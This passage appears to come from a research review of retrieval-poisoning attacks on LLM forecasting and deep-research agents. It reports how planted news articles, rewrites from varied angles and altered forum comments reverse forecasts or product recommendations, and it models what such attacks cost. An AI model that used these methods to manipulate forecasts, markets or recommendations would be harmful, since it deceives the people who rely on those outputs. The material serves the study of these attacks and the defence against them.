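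This favours an attacker who picks an obscure question. An attacker can't usually control how much real news there is about an election or a large company, but can choose from many markets on minor subjects. One of Lu and Zhang's questions was whether Igor Kurganov would win a poker championship. Five planted articles, all of which the system kept, raised the forecast from 0.25 to 0.85, while traders put the chance at about zero.

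The balance between planted and real articles may also explain why five planted articles moved the cautious version of Qwen farther than they moved the basic version, even though the cautious version is instructed to treat single-source reports sceptically. It keeps at most five articles, and on average 3.7 of those were planted. Lu and Zhang attribute the larger shift to this strict selection, which removes real articles faster than planted ones. They changed the instructions and the selection together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but sceptical instructions seem unlikely to make the system easier to move.

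*MIRAGE* (2025) tested ordinary question answering with one planted document, raising the number of documents stating the correct answer from one to five. The attack became less successful with each added correct document, but it still worked with five.

Genuine articles protect forecasts less well than genuine documents protect answers in question answering, where they directly contradict the planted one. Before an event, no genuine article can report the outcome, and few will mention an invented lawsuit or fine, even to deny it. When Zhang and Stadie placed a genuine article next to the planted one, 87% of forecasts went the way the attacker wanted, compared with 86% without the genuine article.

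### Copies and different angles

One planted article reversed 82% of opposed stock forecasts and 74% of opposed yes/no forecasts in Zhang and Stadie's forced tests, and adding more articles did not raise the reversal rate. On the 83 stock questions where the clean forecast was clearly against the attacker, Zhang and Stadie gave the model the planted article plus two rewrites that described the same invented event from other angles. Three of the model's five passages were then fabricated, but the reversal rate was 76%, the same as with one article.

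For these models, extra articles about one event seem to matter only if they make the search more likely to find at least one of them. Zhang and Stadie tested this with the simple forecaster that combines keyword and embedding search and reads five passages. They first added near-copies (reworded versions of the original article). In a second set of questions, they compared four near-copies with four articles that covered the event as a story about company earnings, a competitor, the share price, or the wider economy.

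| Articles in the archive | Exposure | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| *First set, 75 questions* | | |
| 1 | 21% | 28% |
| 2 near-copies | 28% | 37% |
| 4 near-copies | 27% | 29% |
| 8 near-copies | 28% | 29% |
| *Second set, 44 questions* | | |
| 1 | 25% | 26% |
| 4 near-copies | 25% | 25% |
| 4 different angles | 59% | 42% |

If each of eight copies had an independent 21% chance of being found, the search would find at least one 85% of the time. The observed rate was 28%. Near-copies match the same queries about equally well, so when one misses the top five results, the others usually do too.

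Articles with different angles act much more like independent chances. Four independent chances of 25% each would give an exposure of 68%, not far above the observed 59%. A question about a share price can lead a system to search for earnings, competitors or the economy, and one of the four articles is likely to match whichever it chooses. The articles shared no more of the question's vocabulary than the original did, so repeating its words does not explain the result.

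The effect on forecasts is less certain. This system's forecasts reversed 76% of the time with the article and 20% without it, so raising exposure from 25% to 59% should add about 19 percentage points to the overall reversal rate. The observed rise was 15 points, but with 44 questions, the intervals around the overall reversal rates at the two exposure levels overlap widely.

### Why volume mattered more in one study

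Lu and Zhang's extra articles were more varied than Zhang and Stadie's. They had a language model write each one separately, in one of eight formats such as a breaking report, an analysis or a regional reaction. The articles on a question could describe different events, so five articles could give the forecaster five different reasons to change its answer. Zhang and Stadie's rewrites all described a single event. If a model had already rated a fine as too small to sink a company's shares, an article covering the same fine from another angle gave it little reason to change its forecast.

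Their forecasting systems also kept different numbers of articles. Lu and Zhang's system keeps up to ten, and its search found 84% of the planted ones, so a second or third planted article could usually be included alongside the first. Zhang and Stadie's simple forecaster keeps only five, and near-copies compete for those places. In their forced test, the first article already had the top place and a fifth of the context, a much stronger starting position than that of one article among ten.

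The models respond differently to repetition. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. Without a report, the models accepted almost none of the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Ten identical copies | Three different wordings |
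|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

The two small models resemble Lu and Zhang's forecasters, since they accept a claim only occasionally after one report but often after several. Gemini 2.5 Flash resembles the models in Zhang and Stadie's forced test, where the first article produces nearly all of the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more claims after three differently worded reports than after three copies of the same report. Its increase from one report to three copies was too small to be statistically significant.

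All three wordings came from the experimenters, however, so the differences between them were not evidence of independent reporting. Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted to varied wording, which usually accompanies independent confirmation, but an attacker who writes every article can easily vary the wording too.

Both small models accepted fewer claims with ten identical copies than with three. In Lu and Zhang's study, the effect was still growing at ten articles, but those articles were all different texts, which may explain the difference. Acceptance also depended on the apparent publisher. When all three copies appeared to come from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

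Metales and colleagues tested beliefs about people who don't exist, so the model had only the reports to go on. A forecasting model also has background knowledge and real news. But the broad pattern appears in other tasks. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) studied 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models normally preferred claims from governments or newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

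The study that most clearly separates the effect of adding different pages from the effect of repeating one tested product recommendations. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, inserted fabricated pages into the search results of an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. The agent recommended the attacker's product in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two different pages and 77% with three. The different pages posed as separate types of source, such as an institution, a news site and a forum. When the researchers instead repeated one institutional page up to three times, the success rate stayed roughly flat.

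This fits the idea that extra articles help when they look like separate confirmation, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about forecasts. Nobody has given Lu and Zhang's ten varied articles to Zhang and Stadie's newer models, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the articles and how much from the models.

The two studies also never planted several articles on the same side against the rebuilt AIA and Grok systems. The agents in these systems read more passages than the simple forecasters do, so one planted article takes up a much smaller share of the context and leaves more room for a second or third to have an effect.

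### Differences between models

The forced article reversed 75% of opposed stock forecasts for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, 83% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 87% for GPT-5.6 and 97% for Grok 4.20. Grok's figure comes from a smaller set of questions, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between it and the two lowest figures.

Changing the model mattered more than changing the forecasting system around it. When the rebuilt AIA and Grok systems ran on Grok 4.20, the planted article reversed 96% and 93% of opposed forecasts. When they ran on the three models that Zhang and Stadie used throughout (Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash), it reversed 54% and 60%, compared with 80% in the simple forecasters. Reading more genuine passages therefore protected those three models somewhat, while Grok 4.20's forecasts moved with the planted article almost regardless of what surrounded it.

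The differences between models nearly disappeared on yes/no questions. All four models that Zhang and Stadie tested on these questions fell between 73% and 77%, with Grok 4.20 at 74%. A model that is unusually easy to move on share prices may not be unusually easy to move on elections or sports.

Among the small models, Hermes needed more articles than Qwen for the same shift. Five articles raised Hermes's forecasts by 0.157 on average, a shift that the fitted curve for the basic Qwen system reaches with between one and two articles. Yet those five articles reversed 76% of Hermes's opposed forecasts, about the same share as for Qwen. The number of articles needed can therefore depend on whether the goal is to move forecasts by a certain average amount or to reverse them.

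Product recommendations vary even more. When Chen and colleagues used three different fabricated pages, their success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 73% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5's 75% reversal rate on stocks suggests that Sonnet 4.6's resistance may not carry over to forecasting, though the model versions and tasks differ. A model recommending a product can fall back on brands in its training data, but that data doesn't cover whether a regulator fined a company yesterday.

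### Subject, platform and time horizon

Zhang and Stadie found large differences between subjects. The table gives reversal rates from the forced tests with one article. The Grok system ran on Grok 4.20 and the AIA system on the other three models, so part of the gap between those two rows comes from the difference in models.

| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
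| Simple forecaster | 80% | 51% | 88% | 83% |
| Rebuilt AIA system | 54% | 31% | 63% | 62% |
| Rebuilt Grok system | 93% | 33% | 77% | 69% |

Sports forecasts were the hardest to reverse in every system, likely in part because a single piece of news rarely settles a match. For example, AuditForecast's factor of 1.6 for having the better starting pitcher would raise a forecast of 0.35 to only 0.46. An invented political announcement can come much closer to deciding the question, even though Zhang and Stadie did not let any article state the outcome.

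Nineteen of the yes/no questions asked whether a price would be above a certain level on a given date. Zhang and Stadie expected these forecasts to be hard to change, but the forced article reversed 88% of the opposed ones. Under natural retrieval, however, the simple forecaster found the planted article in only 5% of runs, because many genuine price reports ranked above it in the search results. A forced test alone would therefore overstate how easily a planted article can change these forecasts.

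In Lu and Zhang's tests, five articles pushing the basic Qwen system's forecasts upwards produced a net shift of 0.193 on questions from Polymarket, 0.165 on Manifold, 0.158 on INFER and 0.125 on Metaculus. The reversal rates, in the same order, were 74%, 79%, 88% and 58%. INFER supplied only 20 of the 500 questions, so its high reversal rate means little.

Lu and Zhang note that the effect is weaker on Metaculus, where questions run longer and define more precisely what counts as a yes. Precise rules could weaken the effect if they make the model less likely to count a dramatic story that doesn't meet the conditions. If each extra article moved Metaculus forecasts as much as the overall curve implies, matching the effect on Polymarket would take about three times as many articles. This is a rough estimate because Lu and Zhang did not publish separate curves for the platforms.

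Stock questions from ForecastBench give more direct evidence about the effect of the forecast horizon. Zhang and Stadie asked for forecasts on 37 shares 7 and 30 days ahead, with the same article forced into the context. In the simple forecasters, the article reversed 72% of the 7-day forecasts it opposed and 54% of the 30-day ones. The reversal rate fell from 53% to 38% in the rebuilt AIA system and from 95% to 39% in the Grok system.

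Perhaps the 30-day forecasts allowed for a share's recovery from bad news, or gave more weight to its longer trend. With 37 shares the individual estimates are uncertain, but the rate fell in every system. A few more articles might not make up the difference at 30 days. Zhang and Stadie used one article at both horizons, and their test with three forced articles suggests that repeating the same event might add nothing.

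The period the news came from mattered much less. Reversal rates on stocks varied by at most four points across the four collections from February to July 2026, and rates on yes/no questions varied by eight points across the five collections from April to August.

### When two planted articles disagree

When two planted articles support opposite sides, the forecast does not settle in the middle, as the Texas Instruments example showed. Zhang and Stadie tested this on 41 stock questions with the simple forecasters and the three models used throughout.

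Forecasts pointed the attacker's way 86% of the time when the context contained only the attacker's article, and 9% of the time when it contained only the opposing article. With both articles, the figure was 44% when the attacker's came first and 35% when it came second, a difference of about nine percentage points. The articles' content usually decided which one prevailed. The order effect was unusually strong for Texas Instruments, where swapping the articles reversed the forecast. With two copies of each article, the figure was 43%.

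The forecasts remained confident throughout. Their median size was 1.9 times that of the clean forecasts, so few were too small to act on. The forecasts moved in the direction of one report or the other, although two equally credible reports that point in opposite directions should roughly cancel and leave the forecast near where it began.

Zhang and Stadie had another model read the written explanations for the forecasts, and it found that 83% of the explanations mentioned the contradiction. None of the 614 explanations hedged about the direction. One predicted a rise for Texas Instruments on the grounds that an invented $18.5 billion contract mattered more than an invented $2.3 billion lawsuit.

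The required answer format probably contributed. The model was told to give a single figure for the return and never to refuse, so it could express doubt numerically only by forecasting a smaller move. Asking for a range might have revealed more uncertainty. The test also covered only stocks, so it doesn't show whether a yes/no forecast would move towards 0.5.

Results on medical questions are more mixed. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) compared a model's certainty after reading one document with its certainty after reading two that disagreed. Placing a correct document before a wrong one made four models more certain than they were with the wrong one alone. Adding a wrong document to a correct one lowered certainty on average, and lowered it more when the wrong one came first. Conflicting documents can therefore make a model less certain, but in many cases its certainty depends on which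 document influences it more.

Averaging over agents helped only partly. In the rebuilt AIA system, the opposing article reduced the share of forecasts that went in the attacker's direction from 79% to 53%. Because agents sometimes split between the two sides, 13% of the final forecasts shrank to less than half their clean size, compared with 0.3% in the simple forecasters. Even so, fewer final forecasts were too small to act on than in clean runs (61% versus 76%).

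An opposing article is a poor remedy for a planted one. In the simple forecasters, adding one cut the reversal rate from 80% to 41%, still well above the 17% seen in a clean re-run. Neither study tested unequal numbers, such as three articles against one, so they don't show whether a model follows the majority or the single most striking report.

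## How search ranking and the publisher's standing change the effect

A high search ranking makes the system more likely to read a planted article, and a respected publisher's name can make the model more likely to believe it. In the forecasting tests, the article's effect depended heavily on whether the search found it and hardly at all on the publisher's name. Experiments on AI agents that recommend products had more mixed results, because some of those models respond strongly to signs of authority.

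### Place in the search results

Lu and Zhang compared shifts by search rank in their five-article test on the basic Qwen system. When a planted article came first in the search results, the forecast moved by 0.26 on average. The shift was 0.08 when the best-placed article came between seventh and twentieth, and about zero when the search found none of them. Most of the attacks ranked well, and the best-placed of the five articles had an average rank of 3.4.

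These figures don't show that moving an article from tenth place to first would triple its effect, because Lu and Zhang recorded the ranks articles happened to get and did not assign them. When there is little real news on the question, a planted article is more likely to rank first, and planted articles also make up more of what the model reads. When the highest-ranked of five planted articles reaches only tenth place, the search has probably missed some of the others.

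In a test of product recommendations, Chen and colleagues put three fabricated pages at the top, middle or bottom of a list of ten search results and gave the list to an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. When the pages posed as independent sources, the agent recommended the attacker's product in 77% of cases with the pages at the top, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. When the pages cited one another, the rates were 69%, 64% and 65%. Neither set of differences was statistically significant, but a test on 44 questions could miss a modest effect, such as one about the size of the nine-point advantage of coming first in Zhang and Stadie's test of opposing articles.

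An article's position among the texts the model reads therefore seems to matter much less than whether the model reads it at all. In Lu and Zhang's system, the model has a good chance of reading even a low-ranked article, because the relevance rating doesn't depend on search rank. Planted articles scored an average of 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, well above the cut-off of 4, while real ones averaged 3.4. The relevance filter removes mostly real articles, because few of them address the question as directly as one an attacker wrote for it.

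### Share of what the model reads

The shift in Lu and Zhang's test also grew as planted articles made up a larger share of the kept documents. It reached the 0.39 already mentioned on questions where planted articles were at least three quarters of those documents. As with rank, Lu and Zhang did not assign the shares, so a lack of real news could explain part of the increase.

Zhang and Stadie compared the effect of the same article when it made up different shares of the context. It was one of five passages in their simple forecasters and one of about 22 in an agent of the rebuilt AIA Forecaster. Forcing the article into the context changed 60% of the simple forecasters' decisions and 39% of an individual AIA agent's. The article's share of the context was more than three quarters smaller in the AIA agent, but its effect was only about a third smaller. Combining the ten agents into a final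 forecast reduced the rate to 34%.

The written explanations show a similar pattern. A language model judged that the forecast depended on the invented event in 95% of the simple forecaster's explanations, 77% of those from AIA agents and 80% of those from the eight runs inside the rebuilt Grok system. Only 4% to 6% of the explanations questioned whether the event was real. Even with 21 other passages available, an agent usually gave the planted one as a reason for its forecast.

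### How often each kind of search finds the article

Zhang and Stadie ran five simple forecasters on all 183 stock questions with the planted article in the archive. The forecasters search in different ways, but each reads only a few passages.

| Search method | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Embedding search | 2% |
| Three queries written by the model, with the results merged | 4% |
| Up to three rounds of searching and reasoning | 3% |
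| Embedding search, after which the model drops passages it judges incorrect | 3% |
| Keyword and embedding search, with a second model reordering the results | 15% |

In an embedding search, an article about an invented fine against Disney competes with many other passages about Disney. Keyword search ranks exact matches higher, and the reordering model processes the question and each passage together, so both favour an article about that exact company and event. Exposure also depended on the news of the period. For the combined search, it was 7% in one two-week collection and 29% in another. The choice of language model for the forecast had no measurable effect on exposure.

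Lu and Zhang's system also relies on embedding search, yet it found 84% of the planted articles in a far larger archive. It retrieves 20 results, compared with five for Zhang and Stadie's forecaster, and uses the question itself as one of its queries. Many of its questions are also about subjects with little coverage, such as a poker championship, while articles planted for Zhang and Stadie's stock questions compete with two weeks of market news. A planted article's chance of being retrieved therefore probably depends more on the number of real articles on the same narrow subject than on the total size of the archive.

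The systems with several agents found the planted article about 90% of the time. At least one of the AIA system's ten agents read it on 88% of 60 stock questions, which is the exposure rate given earlier. The matching rate was 90% for the Grok system's eight runs and 17% for the simple forecaster with the combined search. On the yes/no questions, exposure was 92% for the AIA system and 28% for the simple forecaster.

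The agents use the same combined search as the simple forecaster, so the difference comes from how many searches they make. Each AIA agent can make up to six searches with queries it writes itself, so the system can make up to 60 before the supervisor starts. Differently worded queries return different articles, which helps in the same way that writing articles from different angles raised exposure in the previous section.

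Even a modest chance for each agent adds up quickly. If ten forecasters each had an independent 17% chance of finding the article, at least one would find it

1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁰ = 84%

of the time, which is close to the 88% observed. On those odds, about two of the ten agents would read the article in a typical exposed run. The agents' chances are not really independent, and Zhang and Stadie give no count of how many agents read it, so the true number could be higher. But an exposure of 88% clearly doesn't mean that most of the system's forecasts used the article.

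### From exposure to reversals

The formula set out earlier combines exposure, the reversal rate when exposed and the noise floor. For the simple forecaster with the combined search, it gave an overall reversal rate of about 28%, based on a 76% reversal rate in runs where the forecaster found the article by itself. For the systems with several agents, the closest available substitute for that 76% is the reversal rate from the forced test. If that rate is close to the rate in runs where these systems find the article themselves, the formula should predict their overall reversal rate under natural retrieval.

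The table compares the formula's predictions with Zhang and Stadie's results. It uses their exposure and forced-test rates for each subject, with noise floors of 20% for stocks and 5% for yes/no questions. Both floors come from the simple forecaster, because the paper gives none for the other two systems.

| System | Stocks: predicted / observed | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
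| Simple forecaster | 30% / 33% | 16% / 16% | 32% / 31% | 27% / 30% |
| Rebuilt AIA system | 50% / 33% | 28% / 22% | 62% / 63% | 56% / 46% |
| Rebuilt Grok system | 86% / 41% | 29% / 26% | 75% / 74% | 58% / 57% |

The formula works well for the simple forecaster, where an exposed run has only one meaning. It badly overstates the effect on stock forecasts for the other two systems. For the AIA system, it gives 0.88 × 54% + 0.12 × 20%, or about 50%, but only 33% of opposed forecasts reversed.

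The main reason is probably that the two tests define exposure differently. In the forced test, every agent receives the planted article at the top of its first search results. Under natural retrieval, a run counts as exposed if only one of the ten agents finds the article, perhaps in its last search after reading two dozen real passages. The other nine may never see it. The forced test on stocks also covered 100 questions and the natural test only 60 of them, which could account for some of the gap.

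The Disney forecast shows why a few exposed agents may not be enough to turn a predicted rise into a fall. The Grok system's clean forecast was a rise of 1.4%, and one of its runs forecast a fall of 3.5% after reading about the invented fine. If only one of eight runs had forecast that fall and the other seven had stayed at 1.4%, the average would still have been a rise of 0.8%. With two such runs it would have been 0.2%, and with three it would have turned negative. In the actual attack, seven of the eight runs forecast a fall, so most of them had presumably found the article or other bad news.

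The formula is almost exactly right for both systems on political questions, possibly because most agents found the article. Exposure was highest for politics, at 97% to 98%. An invented announcement about an election may match nearly any query an agent would write about that election, whereas agents researching a share price search for many different things.

The observed 33% implies a reversal rate of about 35% for exposed AIA runs on stocks, well below the 54% in the forced test. Counting how many agents read the article would show whether partial exposure explains the difference.

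### The publisher's name

To test whether the publisher's name matters, Lu and Zhang labeled the same articles with three kinds of publisher. Five articles raised the basic Qwen system's forecasts by an average of 0.215 when labeled with the names of major news wires, 0.212 with obscure websites, and 0.214 with the outlets that appear most often in the archive. These differences are far smaller than the uncertainty in the first figure, which has a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.23.

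Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores where an article comes from, but the publisher's name may never have reached it. Their printed instructions contain no separate place for the name, and the model forecasts from bullet points about the articles, not from the articles themselves. A summary of a report about Tether's bankruptcy could easily leave out who published it. The result shows that the publisher's name makes no difference to this system, but a model given both names might still treat Reuters and an unknown blog differently.

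The studies by Schuster and by Metales and colleagues, described in the previous section, suggest that models can respond to a source's name when it is shown to them.

Zhang and Stadie gave their forecasters each passage with its date, source and title, and warned that the evidence might be unreliable and should be weighed critically. The planted articles carried invented source names, such as marketpulse-news.com for the Disney story, but they still reversed most opposed forecasts in the forced test, so an unknown publisher is no great obstacle. Zhang and Stadie never put a famous name on the same articles, so their results don't show whether one would have strengthened the effect.

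Publisher names matter much more when software outside the model uses them to restrict which articles the model can read. A later section covers this defence.

### A supervisor that notices weak sourcing

In 29% of attacked runs of the rebuilt AIA system, the supervisor's written reasoning included a comment that the event came from a single wire report or was missing from other coverage.

These doubts almost never changed the forecast. The supervisor was confident enough to override the agents' average in only 10 of 300 runs in the forced test. A supervisor that doubts a report is presumably less confident about what will happen, so the doubt may make an override less likely. Without an override, the final forecast is the agents' average, which includes the forecasts of any agents that believed the report.

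Overrides were slightly more common when the system had to find the planted article by itself, occurring in 15 of 180 runs. In 11 of those 15, the supervisor moved the forecast towards the article, and in all 11 its own extra searches had returned the article. The supervisor runs these searches to settle disagreements between agents. But when only some agents have read about an invented fine, the obvious way to settle the disagreement is to search for the fine, and that search finds the planted article.

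The 29% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the supervisor made the same comment about real articles, which Zhang and Stadie don't report. Genuine breaking news also often starts with a single report. If the supervisor made the comment about real articles nearly as often, its comments would be a poor guide to which reports are false.

### Signs of authority in product recommendations

Chen and colleagues tested more elaborate signs of standing than a label. Their agents ran on 13 models and answered 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which password manager to use. The agent's first search always returned the fabricated pages, so the results resemble those of a forced test. The researchers measured how often the agent recommended the attacker's invented product or service.

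The first of three conditions used one page made to look authoritative, as an institution's study, an expert's forum thread or a practitioner's article. The second used three pages of different types that supported the product without mentioning each other. The third used an authoritative source, a review that cited it, and a forum post that cited both.

| Model | One page claiming authority | Three separate sources | Authority with citations |
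|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7% | 9% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 27% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23% | 34% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 52% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 73% | 66% |
| Average of all 13 | 14% | 25% | 37% |

Comparing the last two columns is the fairest test of authority because both use three pages. Adding an authoritative source and citations raised the average success rate from 25% to 37%. The increase was large for models such as Grok 4.3, but Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not become easier to mislead. Because the source and citations were added together, the citations could account for some or all of the increase.

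Claiming authority did not obviously make a single page more effective. On Gemini 3 Flash, a single page that claimed authority succeeded in 27% of cases, while a single page from the separate-sources condition, which did not emphasise authority, succeeded in 39%. Each group had only 44 cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

The effect also depended on the software around the model. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the default settings of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. The change raised the authority page's success rate by 32 percentage points on Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it by 11 points on DeepSeek V4 Flash and by 9 on MiniMax M2.7. They did not identify which part of OpenClaw caused the differences.

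Signs of authority sometimes mattered here, whereas Lu and Zhang's labels never affected the forecasts. This is probably because Chen and colleagues wrote the authority into the page, with credentials, academic formatting and a suitable web address, so the agent could hardly avoid reading it. Subject matter also had a different effect. The authority page succeeded in only 2% of finance cases, compared with 24% in law and consumer technology, but share prices were among the easiest forecasts to reverse. This fits the earlier point that a model's training data can help with recommendations but not with recent events.

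GPT-5.4-mini seems to resist in this way. It searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely on their existing knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and used the other pages to answer. That approach could in principle work for forecasting too, although the later Claude Sonnet 5 showed little such resistance in Zhang and Stadie's tests.

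Success rates for recommendations may also understate what similar pages could do to a forecast, because an agent either recommends the product or doesn't, while a probability can move partway towards the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues had a language model score, from 0 to 1, how far each answer moved towards that goal. Of the attacks with citations that failed to produce a recommendation, 15% still moved the answer by at least 0.3, compared with 10% for the single authority page.

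### Comments on established pages

An attacker doesn't have to build up a new page's ranking if an established page accepts comments. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. These agents often found the same pages on sites such as Reddit and YouTube when given different questions on a topic.

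The researchers measured a page's reach by its recurrence, the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it. For a page *u* and *n* related questions *q*₁ to *qₙ*,

recurrence(*u*) = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*u* ∈ *R*(*qᵢ*)],

where *R*(*qᵢ*) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question *qᵢ*. The term after the summation sign equals 1 if the set includes *u* and 0 if it doesn't. A discussion thread that the agent retrieves for 12 of 16 related questions has a recurrence of 0.75. The measure covers only reach. A page can recur often but rank too low for the agent to use, or contain nothing the agent finds convincing.

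Zhang and colleagues tested three open systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, with 176 questions in 11 groups. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the preview of the user-written page that each system retrieved most often. Nothing changed on the live page. For the system called Co-STORM, the altered page appeared in 61% of runs, and 51% of the exposed reports mentioned the invented name. The overall rate was therefore

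0.606 × 0.506 = 31%.

This is the same calculation as for forecasts but without a noise floor because, unlike a forecast crossing 0.5, an agent's mention of an invented name will not happen by chance. The researchers observed no mentions in runs where the altered page didn't appear.

Exposure was again the main limit. Co-STORM's report cited the page in every run that retrieved it. Altering three pages, or every page from one forum, raised exposure to only about 66% for Co-STORM but to 79–86% for another system, OmniThink. Once exposed, OmniThink mentioned the invented name less often, probably because it passes on only the three text chunks most similar to each section of its report.

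When the agents read full discussion threads instead of previews, the added text was at most 4% of the thread, but between 30% and 53% of exposed reports still mentioned the name. In the forecasting tests, too, a planted passage could have a large effect while taking up little of the context.

The study suggests that one false comment could affect forecasts on many questions if a system consults the same page for all of them. Prediction markets often list many contracts on the same election or interest-rate decision. Neither forecasting study measured this risk, because each planted article targeted one question. It is unclear how often this would happen, since the number of pages that recurred across questions varied greatly by topic. STORM, one of the systems, retrieved 48 recurring user-written pages for questions about cancelling a Comcast service and only one for questions about weight-loss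 supplements. Systems that search only news archives wouldn't retrieve forum threads at all.

Even agents with access to the whole web differ in how much they use user-written pages. These pages made up 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (three of 748) of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues could see only the citations of these commercial systems, so they couldn't tell whether OpenAI's system avoids user-written pages or reads them without citing them.

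### More credible pages, but not more of them

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, presented the same false claims at three levels of apparent credibility, keeping the number of planted pages constant. They added 770 pages about invented brands to a collection of 72,039 real pages. At the lowest level, personal or community posts simply asserted that the brand was good. At the middle level, the claim appeared in a buying guide, ranking or review. At the highest level, official-looking pages backed it with ratings, certifications, reports and customer feedback.

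Ten models answered 120 shopping questions at each level, once with standard instructions and once with a warning to be cautious. The table gives the average share of exposed runs in which the agent endorsed the brand, even if it only called it "worth considering".

| Instructions | Plain assertion | Guide or review | Apparent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43% | 48% | 51% |
| Cautious | 29% | 36% | 39% |

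More credible pages worked better on average, but most of the effect occurred without them. With standard instructions, a plain assertion in a community post succeeded in 43% of exposed runs, and everything the researchers added raised that by only eight percentage points. This resembles the forecasting result, where articles from unknown publishers had a large effect.

With standard instructions, endorsement rates rose between the lowest and highest levels for eight of the ten models. Claude Opus 4.8's rate rose from 30% to 52%, while Kimi K3's fell from 38% to 36%. The levels differ in page type, surrounding context and apparent corroboration as well as the publisher's standing, so the test can't show how much standing contributed.

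Bi and colleagues also found that agents with cautious instructions looked for and read independent evidence about the brand in 17% of exposed runs at every level, even as endorsements rose. With standard instructions, the agents' average score for identifying what was wrong with the evidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.02 at the lowest level to 0.33 at the highest.

Checking rarely led an agent to drop a brand it had already accepted, mainly because few agents checked after accepting one. With cautious instructions, agents made such a check in only 23 runs across all three levels. In most of those runs the agent then dropped the brand, which suggests that an independent check can work. In the rebuilt AIA system, however, the supervisor's extra searches often found the planted article again.

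Bi and colleagues found that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B agents endorsed invented brands less often when they could search repeatedly than when they had to answer after one search. This held even on questions where both versions had seen the planted pages. It agrees with Zhang and Stadie's forced tests, where the AIA system resisted the planted article better than the simple forecasters running on the same three models. In forecasting, though, the extra searches also make the system much more likely to find the article.

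### Publication in a real outlet

Putting a source's name on a test article is a poor substitute for publication by a real news organisation. Lu and Zhang changed the name attached to an article but kept the article in the same archive, and Chen and colleagues used invented institutions. On the open web, a story from a major wire would probably rank higher in search results, and other outlets would reprint it. Reporters and the company concerned would also notice it, so a denial might appear sooner.

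Invented sources can succeed on the open web without such help. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer-protection investigation from March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations for health bracelets. The case shows that commercial systems can find and rely on planted pages, but it does not measure how often this happens. It also involved many pages about a product nobody had reason to deny. The fabricated election polls of August 2026 spread through real news organisations instead.

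A reputable outlet could therefore strengthen an attack even if its name has no effect on the model. The simple forecaster finds a planted stock article 15% of the time. Its forecast reverses in 76% of runs when it finds the article and 20% when it doesn't, for an overall rate of 28%. If a better-ranked outlet raised the chance of finding the article to 50%, and the model treated the article the same way, the overall rate would rise to 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 20%, or 48%. Whether this is worth the price of placement depends on the system. The rebuilt AIA and Grok systems already find the article in about nine out of ten runs on stocks, so a higher ranking would help there mainly by showing it to more of their agents.

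## Putting a price on a shifted forecast

The number of planted articles doesn't by itself determine an attack's cost, because three articles on an attacker's own website cost far less than three paid press releases. Lu and Zhang list cost per reversal among their measures but report their results in numbers of articles. Neither they nor Zhang and Stadie give a dollar figure for moving a forecasting system that people actually use. But their reversal rates show an attacker's cost as a multiple of the price of one article.

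### The parts of the cost

An attacker's expected spending on one question is roughly

spending = *F* / *N* + (*k* / *i*) × *c* + *r* × *L*.

- *F* is the fixed cost, such as setting up a website, which the attacker spreads over *N* questions.
- *k* is the number of articles that have to reach the archive.
- *i* is the chance that a crawler collects an article before the forecast.
- *c* is the price of one article, including writing and placement.
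- *r* is the chance of being caught, and *L* is the resulting loss.

Writing the articles is probably the smallest part of the cost. Lu and Zhang used a language model small enough to run on one graphics card to write articles of 350 to 500 words. Some contained mistakes, such as a team's record for a season that had not started, but the attack still worked. Zhang and Stadie were stricter and rejected 40 of 230 articles even after two rounds of redrafting. At that standard, an attacker would have to produce about 1.2 articles for each one published and pay someone to read them.

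Placement prices could vary much more. The two studies mention routes ranging from a personal website to a paid press-release wire, but give no prices for them. A more expensive outlet is worth the extra money only if it makes the system more likely to read the article. Additional reversals rise in proportion to exposure, so the outlet imagined in the previous section, which raised the simple forecaster's exposure from 15% to 50%, would be worth up to 3.3 times the price. For the rebuilt AIA system, raising exposure on stocks from 88% to 100% would by itself justify paying only 14% more.

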